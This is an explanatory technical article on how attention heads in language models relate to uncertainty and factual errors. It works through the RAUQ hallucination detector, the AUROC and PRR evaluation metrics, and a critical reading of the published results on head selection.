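# Why only a few attention heads show uncertainty or factual error in language models, and how to select them

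## What is an attention head, and how can it show uncertainty?

Large language models generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Most use the transformer design, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced. A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing a set of attention heads that work in parallel. Each head selects earlier tokens and copies information from them. A model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and anyone who can run the model on their own hardware can record what each head does.

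Language models can write false statements in fluent prose, and researchers have looked for signs of these errors in the models' attention heads. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* that a small number of heads attend less to the preceding token when the model writes something false. Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, used a different measurement and found information about hallucinations spread over many heads. The two findings may not conflict. To see why, we need to know what a head computes and what each study measured.

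### One head during one step

Suppose the prompt is "Ottawa" and the model has so far continued it with "is in", where each word is one token. For each token, the model keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. This vector starts out representing the token itself, and each layer adds its results to it.

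A head multiplies these vectors by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for each token. The query represents what information would be relevant at the current position, the key represents what information a token contains, and the value is the content the head copies if it reads from that token. Suppose the query for the latest token, "in", is (2, 0, 2, 0). The head multiplies each number in the query by the matching number in each key and adds up the products for that key. It then divides each sum by the square root of the number of entries in the key (here √4 = 2), which stops long vectors from producing extreme scores. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the outputs are positive and sum to 1.

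| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | (1, 3, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (10, 0) |
| is | (1, 0, 1, 2) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 10) |
| in | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (10, 10) |

A token's attention weight is the share of the head's attention it gets. Tokens after the current one get a score of minus infinity, and hence a weight of zero, so the head can't use them. The head output is the average of the values, weighted by these shares: 0.24 × (10, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 10) + 0.09 × (10, 10) = (3.3, 7.6). Vaswani and colleagues write the whole computation as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the matrices Q, K and V are the stacked queries, keys and values, and d is the key's length.

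The layer then concatenates the outputs of all its heads and multiplies them by an output projection matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and adding the results, so each head contributes separately to the residual stream. A feed-forward network in the same layer also adds to the stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector for "in" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one (ideally "Canada"), appends it to the text and repeats the process.

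### How many heads there are

Much of the research on heads and errors uses Llama-3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta with about eight billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. Its residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, or 128 per head. The 70B version has 5,120 heads, and the 405B version has 16,128. Even in the 8B model, a 20-token answer produces more than 19,000 attention weights between neighbouring tokens alone.

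The 1,024 heads are not fully separate, however, because groups of them share the same keys and values. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) proposed this arrangement, called grouped-query attention, in *GQA* because loading every head's keys and values from memory at each step slows generation. On a large T5 model, using eight groups cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score across tasks fell only from 47.2 to 47.1. *HydraHead* (2026) calls grouped-query attention the predominant arrangement in modern language models.

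Each layer of Llama-3.1 8B has 32 heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. Each head has its own queries and, as *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) explains, computes its attention independently. The four heads can therefore attend to quite different tokens, but their outputs are always mixtures of the same values. So two "uncertain" heads from one group are weaker evidence than two from different groups, at least when a study measures the heads' outputs.

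### Where a head reads and what it passes on

There are two things to record from a head, its attention weights and its output vector, and they can come apart. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of tokens to read from is separable from the choice of what to copy. In the example above, change the value of "is" from (0, 10) to (0, −10). The attention weights stay exactly as they were, but the output becomes (3.3, −5.8). Conversely, if all three tokens had the same value, the output would be the same whatever the weights. So a report that most heads "show nothing" is incomplete until it names the measure. The main ones are these:

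- Previous-token attention is the attention weight from a token to the token immediately before it. In the example it is 0.67.
- The share of attention on the prompt is the sum of the weights on the prompt's tokens, here 0.24.
- The entropy of the attention weights, −Σ p ln p, measures how widely the head spreads its attention. Here it is 0.83, against a maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for three equal weights.
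- The accuracy of a probe on the output vector is the rate at which a small classifier, trained on a head's outputs, correctly predicts whether an answer is right.

Studies calculate these measures in different ways. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) average the weights over the prompt tokens instead of summing them. They reason that a model that attends little to its source text is probably relying on what it learned in training. Van Dijk subtracts the actual entropy from the maximum, which gives 0.27 in the example, so a high value means concentrated attention.

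None of these numbers measures uncertainty by definition. A head may put most of its weight on the previous token for grammatical reasons, and many heads put a large share on the first token regardless of its meaning. Entropy is especially ambiguous. Van Dijk suggests that evenly spread attention (high entropy) occurs where the model lacks reliable knowledge, but also that hallucinations arise when attention concentrates on misleading tokens (low entropy). Both could be true, in which case a researcher needs answers marked right or wrong to learn whether high or low entropy signals error in each head.

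### Uncertainty, error and two kinds of hallucination

Uncertainty is a property of the model's probabilities, while error depends on whether its answer matches the facts. A model can therefore be confident and wrong, for example if it gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95 as the capital of Australia.

Language models give wrong answers with high certainty often enough to matter. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) picked questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then reworded the prompt slightly, for instance in the voice of a child who needs help with a school project. They collected the cases where the model now answered wrongly. In 10% to 40% of these, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Many correct answers came with low certainty. Because the prompts were chosen to provoke mistakes, the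 percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they show that even a perfect measure of uncertainty would miss some errors and flag some correct answers.

A model can also be confidently wrong because it has learned something false. *HACK* (2025) separates the two cases by sorting hallucinations according to how certain the model is and whether it is capable of the correct answer. A head that reacts to the model's uncertainty can't detect a falsehood the model has learned and states with confidence. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that most of the false answers their head-based score had rated as safe were common misbeliefs.

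"Wrong" also has two meanings. In an example from Hajji and colleagues, a supplied text gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998, which is factually correct but contradicts the text. They call this an intrinsic hallucination, and reserve "extrinsic" for answers the training data doesn't support, such as invented facts about a real person. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) instead defines an extrinsic hallucination as output that can't be verified from either the source text or outside knowledge. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses the plainest terms, faithfulness to the source and factuality about the world.

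A signal can work for one kind of error and fail for the other. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 uncertainty scores on three older open models. Most scores separated right from wrong answers moderately or well on short factual questions without a source text, but performed close to chance on faithfulness to a supplied text. Changing the dataset while keeping the same model reordered the scores almost at random. Rankings of attention heads probably also depend on the dataset.

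### Two scores for a detector

Most studies evaluate a detector by AUROC or the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). For example, four answers might have uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, where the first and third are correct and the other two are wrong.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two wrong answers have uncertainties of 0.8 and 0.3, and two correct answers have 0.4 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a wrong answer with a correct one, and the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in all of them except 0.3 and 0.4, so the AUROC is 0.75.

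A good AUROC does not show what a detector has picked up. When Agnimo and colleagues tested faithfulness in Llama-2 13B, answer length alone reached an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for a score built from attention weights. Longer answers were more likely to contain errors, with at least one in 85% of the longest fifth and 27% of the shortest fifth.

PRR measures how much the average quality of the answers rises when one discards the most uncertain ones. The table compares discarding by uncertainty with discarding the wrong answers first, which is the best possible order. Discarding at random leaves the average at 0.50.

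| Answers discarded | Quality of the rest, most uncertain first | Quality of the rest, best order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

PRR is the detector's gain over random divided by the best possible gain. Adding up the gains row by row gives 0.67 for the detector and 1.17 for the best order, so PRR is about 0.57. A PRR of 0 means the detector is no better than random, and a negative PRR means it is worse. Unlike AUROC, PRR also works with graded quality, such as a summary that is mostly right. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) prefers PRR because it is less sensitive to the proportion of wrong answers in the data.

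Comparing PRR figures can be misleading because papers compute them over different parts of the curve. Agnimo and colleagues use the whole curve, from discarding no answers to discarding all of them. Vazhentsev and colleagues stop at half, because hardly anyone would discard more than that. In the example, stopping at half, after two discarded answers, lowers the PRR from 0.57 to 0.25 with no change in the detector.

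### Four different claims about "a few heads"

The statement that only a few heads show uncertainty or error can mean four things, and each needs its own evidence.

1. A few heads show a pattern. Some measure, say previous-token attention, differs between correct and incorrect text in those heads and hardly differs in the others.
2. A few heads are enough for detection. A detector that reads only those heads does about as well as one that reads all of them.
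3. A few heads are necessary for detection. A detector gets clearly worse when researchers remove those heads from its inputs.
4. A few heads cause the errors. When researchers silence or alter those heads inside the running model, its errors change.

An attention head can be enough to detect uncertainty without being necessary to the model's signal. If twenty heads carry nearly the same signal, any one of them is enough for detection, but none is necessary because the other nineteen carry the signal without it. A reader who saw only one of these results would misjudge where the information is.

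Showing that a head causes errors is even harder. Removing a head from a detector doesn't change the model's text, so this kind of test can't show that the head caused an error. The head may only reflect a mistake that began elsewhere, such as in a feed-forward network several layers earlier. A head can also cause errors without any pattern in its attention weights. For example, it might attend to the same token every time but sometimes pass on the wrong fact.

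## What was seen in the few heads that react to errors?

Vazhentsev and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 8B what King Henry is holding in the *Portrait of Henry VIII*. The correct answer was gloves and a dagger, but the model mentioned a falcon. The researchers then plotted how much each of the 32 heads in layer 29 attended to the previous token at each token of the answer. Most heads gave the previous token little weight throughout. Head 25 gave it relatively high weight at the correct tokens, but the weight dropped sharply at "falcon".

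The team first posted the work in May 2025 as *Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, with tests on four models. A longer version, with tests on nine models, appeared in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The team calls heads like head 25 "uncertainty-aware" and argues that a small number of them capture how a model behaves when it is uncertain.

The falcon example fits this idea, but it also fits others. "Falcon" is false, but it also answers the question and may have been harder to predict than the words around it. A head whose attention falls whenever the model supplies new information would produce the same plot. It would help to see whether head 25's attention also falls when the model correctly names the gloves and the dagger.

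### Ten more examples

The appendix to the ICML version has ten more plots of this kind, seven of which are in the table below.

| Task | Model and layer | Question or source text | Token marked as wrong | Why the researchers count it as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Llama-3.1 8B, 30 | Where fortune cookies originated | Japan | The accepted answers are San Francisco, California, or an unknown place |
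| Question | Llama-3.1 8B, 30 | Which UFO many scientists have shown to be extraterrestrial | Roswell UFO | There is no such UFO |
| Question | Gemma-2 9B, 25 | Who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" | Mozart | It is a French folk song, or has no recorded composer |
| Question | Gemma-2 9B, 25 | Where to see real ghosts | a cemetery | There is no such place |
| Summary | Llama-3.1 8B, 30 | A man's conviction for benefit fraud | 10 (months) | The article gives no length for the sentence |
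| Summary | Llama-3.1 8B, 30 | The sale of a copy of Ireland's 1916 proclamation | 50,000 (euros) | The article gives no price |
| Summary | Llama-3.1 8B, 30 | A boy hit by a car in London | 15 (years old) | The article gives no age |

The other three are translations from French, all from layer 29 of Llama-3.1 8B. In two of them the model translated an expression too literally, and in the third it gave a key word the wrong meaning.

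The examples cover several kinds of error. The invented numbers in the summaries are unfaithful to the article but could still be true, since the boy may really have been 15. The translations contain no false claims about the world. If the same kind of drop occurs in all these cases, it probably isn't a response to factual falsehood. The model's uncertainty is a better candidate, because a model that has to guess a price or an age has many plausible numbers to choose from. But the plots don't compare a token's attention with its probability, so they can't show whether false tokens differ from true ones that were equally hard to predict.

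The model's answer in the fortune cookie example is defensible and may be correct, because historians have traced very similar cookies to nineteenth-century Japan. If it is correct, the head's attention dropped at a true word.

Vazhentsev and colleagues write that the layer and head vary, but that they saw the pattern consistently in every model they tested. The published plots come from only two of the nine models, and nine of the eleven plots are from Llama-3.1 8B. The plots are examples and don't measure how often the same heads' attention falls at true words or stays high at false ones.

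### The best and worst answers

To go beyond single examples, the researchers turned to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. They ranked Llama-3.1 8B's answers with an automatic quality score called AlignScore, and labelled the top 10 "correct" and the bottom 10 "incorrect". For each head in layers 23 and 29, they then averaged the previous-token attention over the whole answer:

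ā = (1/(N − 1)) × (a₂ + a₃ + … + a_N)

N is the number of tokens in the answer, and aᵢ is the previous-token attention at token i. The sum starts at the second token because the first has no earlier answer token to attend to. Some heads had consistently higher averages for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

This comparison partly addresses the problem with "falcon". Correct answers also contain words that answer the question, so if the answers were otherwise similar, a head that reacted equally to all such words wouldn't produce a gap between the groups.

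However, a gap between averages is different from a drop at one false word. If a head usually gives the preceding token a weight of 0.6, but only 0.1 at a single false word, its average over a 20-token answer falls only from 0.6 to 0.575. A large gap would therefore suggest that the answers were very short, or that attention was lower across much of the incorrect answers, including at many words that weren't false. Such a widespread drop would still help flag incorrect answers, but would be less useful for finding the false word.

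The 20 answers are also only 2.4% of the set, and they come from its two extremes, so the gap between them can be much larger than the gap between a typical correct answer and a typical incorrect one. The two groups answer different questions, so they may differ in length, topic or phrasing. Length is a concern because Agnimo and colleagues found that it could predict errors better than a score built from attention weights.

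In a second comparison, the researchers counted answers with an AlignScore above 0.9 as correct and those below 0.1 as incorrect. This removed the limit of ten answers per group but still left out answers with scores in between. The researchers also plotted answer quality against average attention in the selected head and found what they call a notable correlation, though they give no coefficient in the text. A correlation is more informative than a comparison of extremes if it holds among middling answers, where users most need help.

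### What AlignScore measures

AlignScore is a number between 0 and 1 produced by a separate trained model. On TruthfulQA, Vazhentsev and colleagues use it to measure how closely the meaning of an answer matches a reference answer from the dataset. For summaries, they use it to measure faithfulness to the source article. They evaluate translations with COMET instead.

AlignScore can mislabel answers. It may give a low score to a true answer that is missing from the references, as might happen with "Japan", or a high score to a false answer that resembles the reference, such as "gloves and a sword". It also scores the answer as a whole, so it can't show which word was wrong.

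If AlignScore mislabels answers at random, it mixes correct and incorrect answers together, which makes the gap in attention between the two groups look smaller than it is. Systematic mistakes are worse because they can create a gap where there is none. Suppose AlignScore favours short answers in stock phrases, and a head attends strongly to the preceding token within stock phrases. The head's attention would then appear to depend on whether an answer is true, when it actually depends on style. Using only scores above 0.9 and below 0.1 probably removes many borderline cases, but it wouldn't remove this bias.

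Results from a second team, Hajji and colleagues, do little to rule out such a bias, because that team also used AlignScore to judge answers on all but one of its datasets. They labelled the remaining dataset, about entities that don't exist, by hand.

Vazhentsev and colleagues themselves judged the truthfulness of the 20 TruthfulQA answers that their finished detector rated most uncertain and the 20 it rated least uncertain. They found errors in 95% of the first group and 50% of the second. This suggests that the detector's success on TruthfulQA isn't just a product of AlignScore. It is weaker evidence about the heads, because the detector combines their attention with the model's token probabilities, which alone might have produced much of the difference.

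### One head against the average of all heads

The claim that only some heads are useful is based mainly on another comparison. The researchers compared the head with the highest average previous-token attention in a layer to the mean of all heads in that layer. The selected head's attention differed clearly between correct and incorrect answers, but averaging over all heads hid most of the difference.

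Arithmetic explains some of this. In a hypothetical layer of 32 heads, one head's weight is 0.60 for correct answers and 0.40 for incorrect ones, while the other 31 stay at 0.05 for both.

| | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Absolute fall | Percentage fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected head | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 33% |
| Mean of all 32 heads | 0.067 | 0.061 | 0.006 | 9% |

Averaging one head's fall with 31 unchanged heads makes the absolute fall 32 times smaller. The percentage fall is more informative, and the researchers plotted both. If every head had lost a third of its weight, the mean would also have fallen by a third. A much smaller percentage fall in the mean therefore shows that the heads' weights did not all fall by the same proportion. The other 31 may still have changed, since some could have risen while others fell, leaving the mean almost unchanged.

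A small difference can still be useful. If the mean of all heads varies little from one answer to the next, a fall of 0.006 could separate correct from incorrect answers as well as a fall of 0.2 in a noisy head. Hajji and colleagues call their identification of a single uncertainty-aware head "purely observational" and warn that it may miss signals in other heads. When they replaced the selected head with the mean of all heads, the detector's AUROC over all their datasets rose slightly on five of six models, for example from 0.794 to 0.801 on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1 8B. So the clear contrast in the plots doesn't by itself make the selected head better for detection.

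### Up to six tokens back

Vazhentsev and colleagues also compared the attention weights on each of the six tokens before the current one in correct and incorrect answers. The weights differed substantially only for the nearest two tokens, and the difference was much larger for the nearest. It was almost zero for the other four.

A head's attention weights sum to 1, so any weight the nearest token loses must go to other tokens. Most of it must have gone to tokens more than six back, such as those in the prompt, or to the current token itself, because the weights on the third to sixth tokens back hardly changed and the difference at the second is too small to account for the loss.

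To explain the shift, the researchers suggest that attention to the previous token reflects the model's confidence that the next word follows naturally from it. When the model hallucinates, they argue, it relies more on general expectations about what usually comes next, or on a rough sense of the topic, and attention moves away from the immediate context. The lack of change at the third to sixth tokens is compatible with this account, but a fuller test would have to show where the attention went. A move to the relevant part of the prompt would look more like a search for evidence than reliance on general expectations, while a move to the first token might mean that the head was adding little at that step.

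### How many heads react?

The researchers conclude that the pattern appears only in "a small subset" of heads, but they don't say how many, or how large a drop a head must show to count. The comparison of the ten best and ten worst answers covers two layers, or 64 of the model's 1,024 heads. Among that many heads, some would probably differ between two groups of ten by chance. The detector reads layers 10 to 22 in this model, but both of the compared layers are outside that range, and so are the layers in the plots of single answers from Llama-3.1 8B.

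The researchers selected the heads with the highest average attention to the previous token. This method ignores which answers are correct, so they couldn't have picked a head just because it happened to separate these particular answers. But it also favours heads whose attention has the most room to fall. A head that normally gives the previous token a weight of 0.03 can't drop by 0.2, however strongly it responds to errors. The low, steady heads in the falcon plot may therefore still carry information about errors in their other attention weights or in their outputs.

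The detector's selection rule doesn't show how many heads react to errors either. It always picks one head per layer, which is 3% of the heads in Llama-3.1 8B, whether half the heads react to errors or none do.

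## How does the RAUQ method choose heads, and how much does the choice add?

Vazhentsev and colleagues used the drops in attention to build a detector called Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification (RAUQ). It picks one head per layer, combines that head's attention with the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, and gives the whole answer one uncertainty score. RAUQ beats most other detectors on average, but token probabilities alone achieve most of its performance. The published tests don't show how much worse RAUQ would perform with different heads.

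### How RAUQ scores an answer

RAUQ runs once the model has finished its answer, and it has four steps:

1. In each layer, average every head's previous-token attention over the answer, and select the head with the highest average.
2. Give each token a confidence. For the first token this is simply its probability, c₁ = s₁. For every later token it is cᵢ = α × sᵢ + (1 − α) × aᵢ × cᵢ₋₁, where sᵢ is the token's probability, aᵢ is the selected head's previous-token attention, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the token's own probability counts.
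3. Take the negative logarithm of each confidence and average these over the answer. The result is the layer's uncertainty.
4. Take the highest uncertainty among the middle layers.

The selection rule uses no information about which answers are correct. In Llama-3.1 8B, it picks 13 of the 1,024 heads for each answer, one in each of layers 10 to 22.

The researchers did need some answers of known quality to set α. They chose 0.2 using a small set of examples for Llama-3.1 8B and kept that value for other base models (models without extra training to follow instructions).

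The second step carries confidence forward because an earlier mistake can make a model sure of the words that follow. After wrongly writing "falcon", for instance, it may be almost certain of "on his wrist". The table shows this step for a four-token answer with α = 0.2.

| Token | Probability | Attention | Confidence | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | none | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.59 | 0.52 |
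| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.19 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.19 = 0.27 | 1.31 |

The layer's uncertainty is the average of the last column, 0.90. The fourth token has a high probability and normal attention, but its confidence is low because the third token's was low. If the attention at the third token had stayed at 0.6, the uncertainty would have been 0.61. Attention strongly affects the result in this example. With attention kept at 0.6, lowering the third token's probability from 0.7 to 0.2 would raise the uncertainty from 0.61 to only 0.71.

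RAUQ's score also depends partly on the answer's length, even though the third step divides by the number of tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9 and every attention weight is 0.6, a four-token answer gets an uncertainty of 0.56 and a 20-token answer gets 0.95. This happens because the formula doesn't apply the attention factor to the first token, which makes up more of the average in a short answer.

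### Which attention weight the code uses

The paper describes aᵢ both as the weight from token i to token i − 1 and as the weight on token i − 1 while the model generates token i. These are different weights because token i doesn't exist yet while the model is choosing it, so the latest query belongs to token i − 1.

Several of the researchers helped develop LM-Polygraph, an open-source library that includes RAUQ. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.greedy_probs* records the attention weights while the model generates each token. RAUQ then uses the weight that token i − 1 gives to itself. In the earlier example, where the model has "Ottawa is in" and is about to write "Canada", this is the 0.09 that "in" gives to itself, not the 0.67 it gives to "is".

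The experiments probably used this code. If so, head 25's attention had already fallen before the model wrote "falcon", so the drop would reflect the model's state as it chose that word and couldn't have been a reaction to the false word itself. That would be further evidence that these heads respond to uncertainty rather than falsehood.

### Results on nine models

The researchers tested RAUQ on twelve datasets: seven for question answering, three for summarization and two for translation into English. They used nine models, ranging in size from SmolLM-2, with 360 million parameters, to Llama-3.1 70B. The table gives the mean PRR over all twelve datasets for the four models with the most detailed results.

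| Model | RAUQ | Perplexity | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.413 | 0.370 | Perplexity, 0.370 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.335 | 0.331 | Perplexity, 0.331 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.422 | 0.385 | Focus, 0.392 |
| Falcon-3 10B | 0.351 | 0.326 | Perplexity, 0.326 |

Perplexity is the most informative method to compare with RAUQ because it ignores attention. It averages the tokens' negative log probabilities, as RAUQ does when α = 1. Focus also uses token probabilities and attention, but combines them differently.

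RAUQ has the best average on all four models, but its lead over perplexity ranges from 0.043 down to 0.004. Its average AUROC over the same models is 0.716, compared with 0.710 for perplexity. RAUQ adds less than 1% to the computation, while the researchers found that methods that generate several answers and compare them add 400% to 800%. Perplexity also adds almost no computation, so efficiency is not a reason to prefer RAUQ to it.

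How RAUQ compares with other methods varies widely by task, which the averages don't show. On German-to-English translation, RAUQ beat every other method on all four models. On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, the probability of the whole answer worked better than RAUQ on all four. On CoQA, which consists of conversations about a text, Semantic Density, a method that compares sampled answers, did best on all four.

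RAUQ did poorly on TruthfulQA, even though the researchers had used that dataset to illustrate the drops in attention. Perplexity beat it on three of the four models. On Qwen-2.5 7B, RAUQ's PRR was −0.020, slightly worse than random, while perplexity reached 0.156 and the best method 0.340. A pattern that appears in selected examples may therefore not help detect errors across the whole dataset.

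Results on the smallest and largest models were also mixed. Averaged over SmolLM-2, Llama-3.2 1B and Llama-3.1 70B, RAUQ scored 0.401 and the next best method 0.385. But on summaries by the two small models, even the probability of the whole answer did better than RAUQ. The paper's text ranks RAUQ second for the 70B model on question answering, but its table shows eight methods with higher scores.

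### Detectors trained on labelled answers

RAUQ needs no training, which is an advantage on new kinds of data. The researchers compared it with seven detectors that learn from answers of known quality, using Llama-3.1 8B and ten datasets. When each detector was trained and tested on the same dataset, five of the seven beat RAUQ's mean PRR of 0.432. TAD, which learns from attention weights, scored highest at 0.538. Lookback Lens, which also learns from attention, scored 0.495.

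The researchers then trained the detectors on every dataset except the one used for testing. TAD fell to 0.220 and Lookback Lens to 0.166, and the best of the seven detectors scored 0.279. RAUQ stayed at 0.432 because it requires no training.

The first comparison suggests that attention contains more information about errors than RAUQ extracts. The second suggests that much of what the trained detectors learned was specific to their datasets. Neither isolates the effect of choosing heads, because the detectors differ from RAUQ in many other ways.

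### How much attention adds to token probabilities

To find out which parts of RAUQ matter, the researchers changed its confidence formula and measured the mean PRR on Llama-3.1 8B again.

| Change to the formula | Mean PRR |
|---|---|
| None | 0.413 |
| Use the previous token's probability instead of its confidence | 0.399 |
| Remove the previous token's confidence | 0.388 |
| Remove attention | 0.330 |
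| Multiply probability by attention, with no α | 0.322 |

Removing attention lowers performance by 0.083, while no longer carrying confidence forward lowers it by 0.025. This difference is weak evidence that attention matters more, because the version without attention is a poor baseline. It still carries confidence forward, yet it does worse than perplexity, which uses neither attention nor carried-forward confidence.

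Comparisons between tables in this paper need care. RAUQ's PRR on Llama-3.1 8B's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles is 0.452 in one table, 0.189 in another and 0.157 in a third. The comparison with perplexity is safer, because the two tables involved give the same RAUQ scores on eleven of the twelve datasets and nearly the same score on the other. Attention and carried-over confidence together add 0.043 PRR over perplexity.

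About half of that gain comes from SciQ, a dataset of science questions, where RAUQ scores 0.506 and perplexity scores 0.244. Without SciQ, the average gain over perplexity falls to 0.023. RAUQ also beats perplexity on SciQ by at least 0.11 for each of the other three models in the main results table.

Answer length may explain part of the gain on SciQ. The probability of the whole answer, which tends to be lower for longer answers, scores 0.459. Perplexity uses the same token probabilities but divides by length, and scores 0.244. So length seems to help identify wrong answers on this dataset, and RAUQ's formula also tends to rate longer answers as more uncertain.

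The version without attention doesn't show whether RAUQ's gain on SciQ comes from what the heads attend to. Removing attention is the same as setting every weight to 1, which also removes the effect of length in the example with equal probabilities. A fairer test would set every weight to a constant such as 0.6. If RAUQ still did well on SciQ, attention would explain little of the gain there. The researchers' comparison of formulas doesn't include this test.

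### How much the choice of heads adds

The most direct evidence on head selection comes from an older method, the Attention Score, which Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues proposed in *LLM-Check* (2024) and which uses all the heads in a layer. The score treats a head's attention weights as a square matrix, with a row for each token and a column for each token it could attend to. No token can attend to later ones, so every entry above the diagonal is zero. The determinant is therefore the product of the diagonal entries, which are each token's attention weight on itself.

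The Attention Score takes the logarithm of this determinant, divides it by the number of tokens, and combines the results from all the heads in the layer. For example, if three tokens have self-attention weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.09, the determinant is 0.045, its logarithm is −3.10, and the head's score is −1.03. The first weight is always 1 because the first token can attend only to itself.

The Attention Score from layer 21 of Llama-2 7B reached an AUROC of 0.72 on passages that people had checked for hallucinations, compared with 0.53 for perplexity. It reached only 0.54 on summaries the same model had written from supplied texts. Sriramanan and colleagues also found that performance could vary widely between layers.

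Vazhentsev and colleagues added parts of RAUQ to this method one at a time. They first removed the prompt, so that the score used only the answer's tokens, and then used only the selected heads instead of all of them. Both versions of their paper report the mean PRR on Llama-3.1 8B.

| Method | 2025 version | ICML version |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Score | 0.051 | 0.069 |
| Answer tokens only | 0.163 | 0.101 |
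| Answer tokens only, selected heads | 0.198 | 0.144 |
| RAUQ | 0.400 | 0.413 |

Selecting heads added 0.035 in the first version and 0.043 in the second, which is only a small part of the gap to RAUQ. Most of the rest comes from adding token probabilities and carrying confidence forward.

In the 2025 version, 87% of the improvement came from two datasets. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, selection raised PRR from 0.232 to 0.414. On MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, it raised PRR from −0.305 to −0.113, which is still worse than random. Across the other ten datasets, the average gain was less than 0.006, and on one set of summaries PRR fell from 0.595 to 0.547. The MMLU result is weak evidence about drops within a sentence, because the researchers limited answers there to three tokens, so a head's average previous-token attention covers at most two weights.

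The Attention Score baseline may also be weaker than its inventors intended. The version in LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.attention_score* sums the logarithms without dividing by the number of tokens, so longer texts tend to get higher uncertainty. It also uses the middle layer by default, while Sriramanan and colleagues reported their best results from later layers. If the comparison used these settings, removing the prompt may have helped mainly because it eliminated differences in prompt length.

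### Would other heads work as well?

Because RAUQ chooses heads afresh for each answer, it could miss a drop in a head's weights. Suppose one head gives weights of 0.6 and 0.1 in a three-token answer, and another gives 0.4 and 0.4. RAUQ picks the second head because its average is higher, even though only the first head's weights drop.

Choosing heads anew for each answer seems to make little difference. The researchers used 100 validation examples per task to select one head in each layer, then kept those heads for every answer. The mean PRR was 0.394, compared with 0.395 when RAUQ chose heads for each answer as usual. They conclude that the automatic choice is already close to optimal.

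Another explanation is that many heads would work about as well. Running RAUQ with randomly picked heads, or with the heads that have the lowest average attention, would help distinguish the two explanations. If PRR fell sharply, the rule would be finding special heads, but if PRR hardly changed, the selection would be adding little. Vazhentsev and colleagues report neither test. The closest substitute is the earlier experiment by Hajji and colleagues, in which the mean of all heads usually did slightly better than the selected head.

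Very few heads can be enough when RAUQ combines them with token probabilities. On six datasets, using only layer 22 of Llama-3.1 8B, and so only one head per answer, gave a mean PRR of 0.385, compared with 0.380 for all 13 middle layers. However, layer 22 was the best only in hindsight, and someone without labelled answers wouldn't have known to choose it.

Layer 30 alone scored 0.320, barely above perplexity's average of 0.315 on the same datasets. Yet five of the eleven published plots of single answers come from that layer. A clear drop in a plot therefore doesn't reliably show how useful a layer is for detection.

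The researchers also replaced the attention weights with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of a network's input contributed to its output. They applied this method to the output projection after each set of heads, divided that projection into equal segments to stand in for heads, and left the rest of RAUQ unchanged. The mean PRR over seven datasets was 0.440, compared with 0.444 for the original RAUQ.

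They present using gradients in place of attention weights as a way to apply RAUQ to models without ordinary attention. The result also weakens the case that RAUQ depends on drops in attention weights. Perplexity averages 0.377 on the same seven datasets, so the gradients kept nearly all of RAUQ's advantage over it. The gradients may track the same signal as the attention weights, or RAUQ's formula may work with many kinds of number in that position. Testing the formula with shuffled attention weights would help separate these explanations.

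### Less weight on attention in instruction-tuned models

Most people use instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. For these models, Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced each token's probability with the maximum possible entropy minus the actual entropy. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so the new value is high when the model strongly favours a few tokens. They also raised α from 0.2 to 0.9. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.rauq* also uses 0.9 as the default for this variant.

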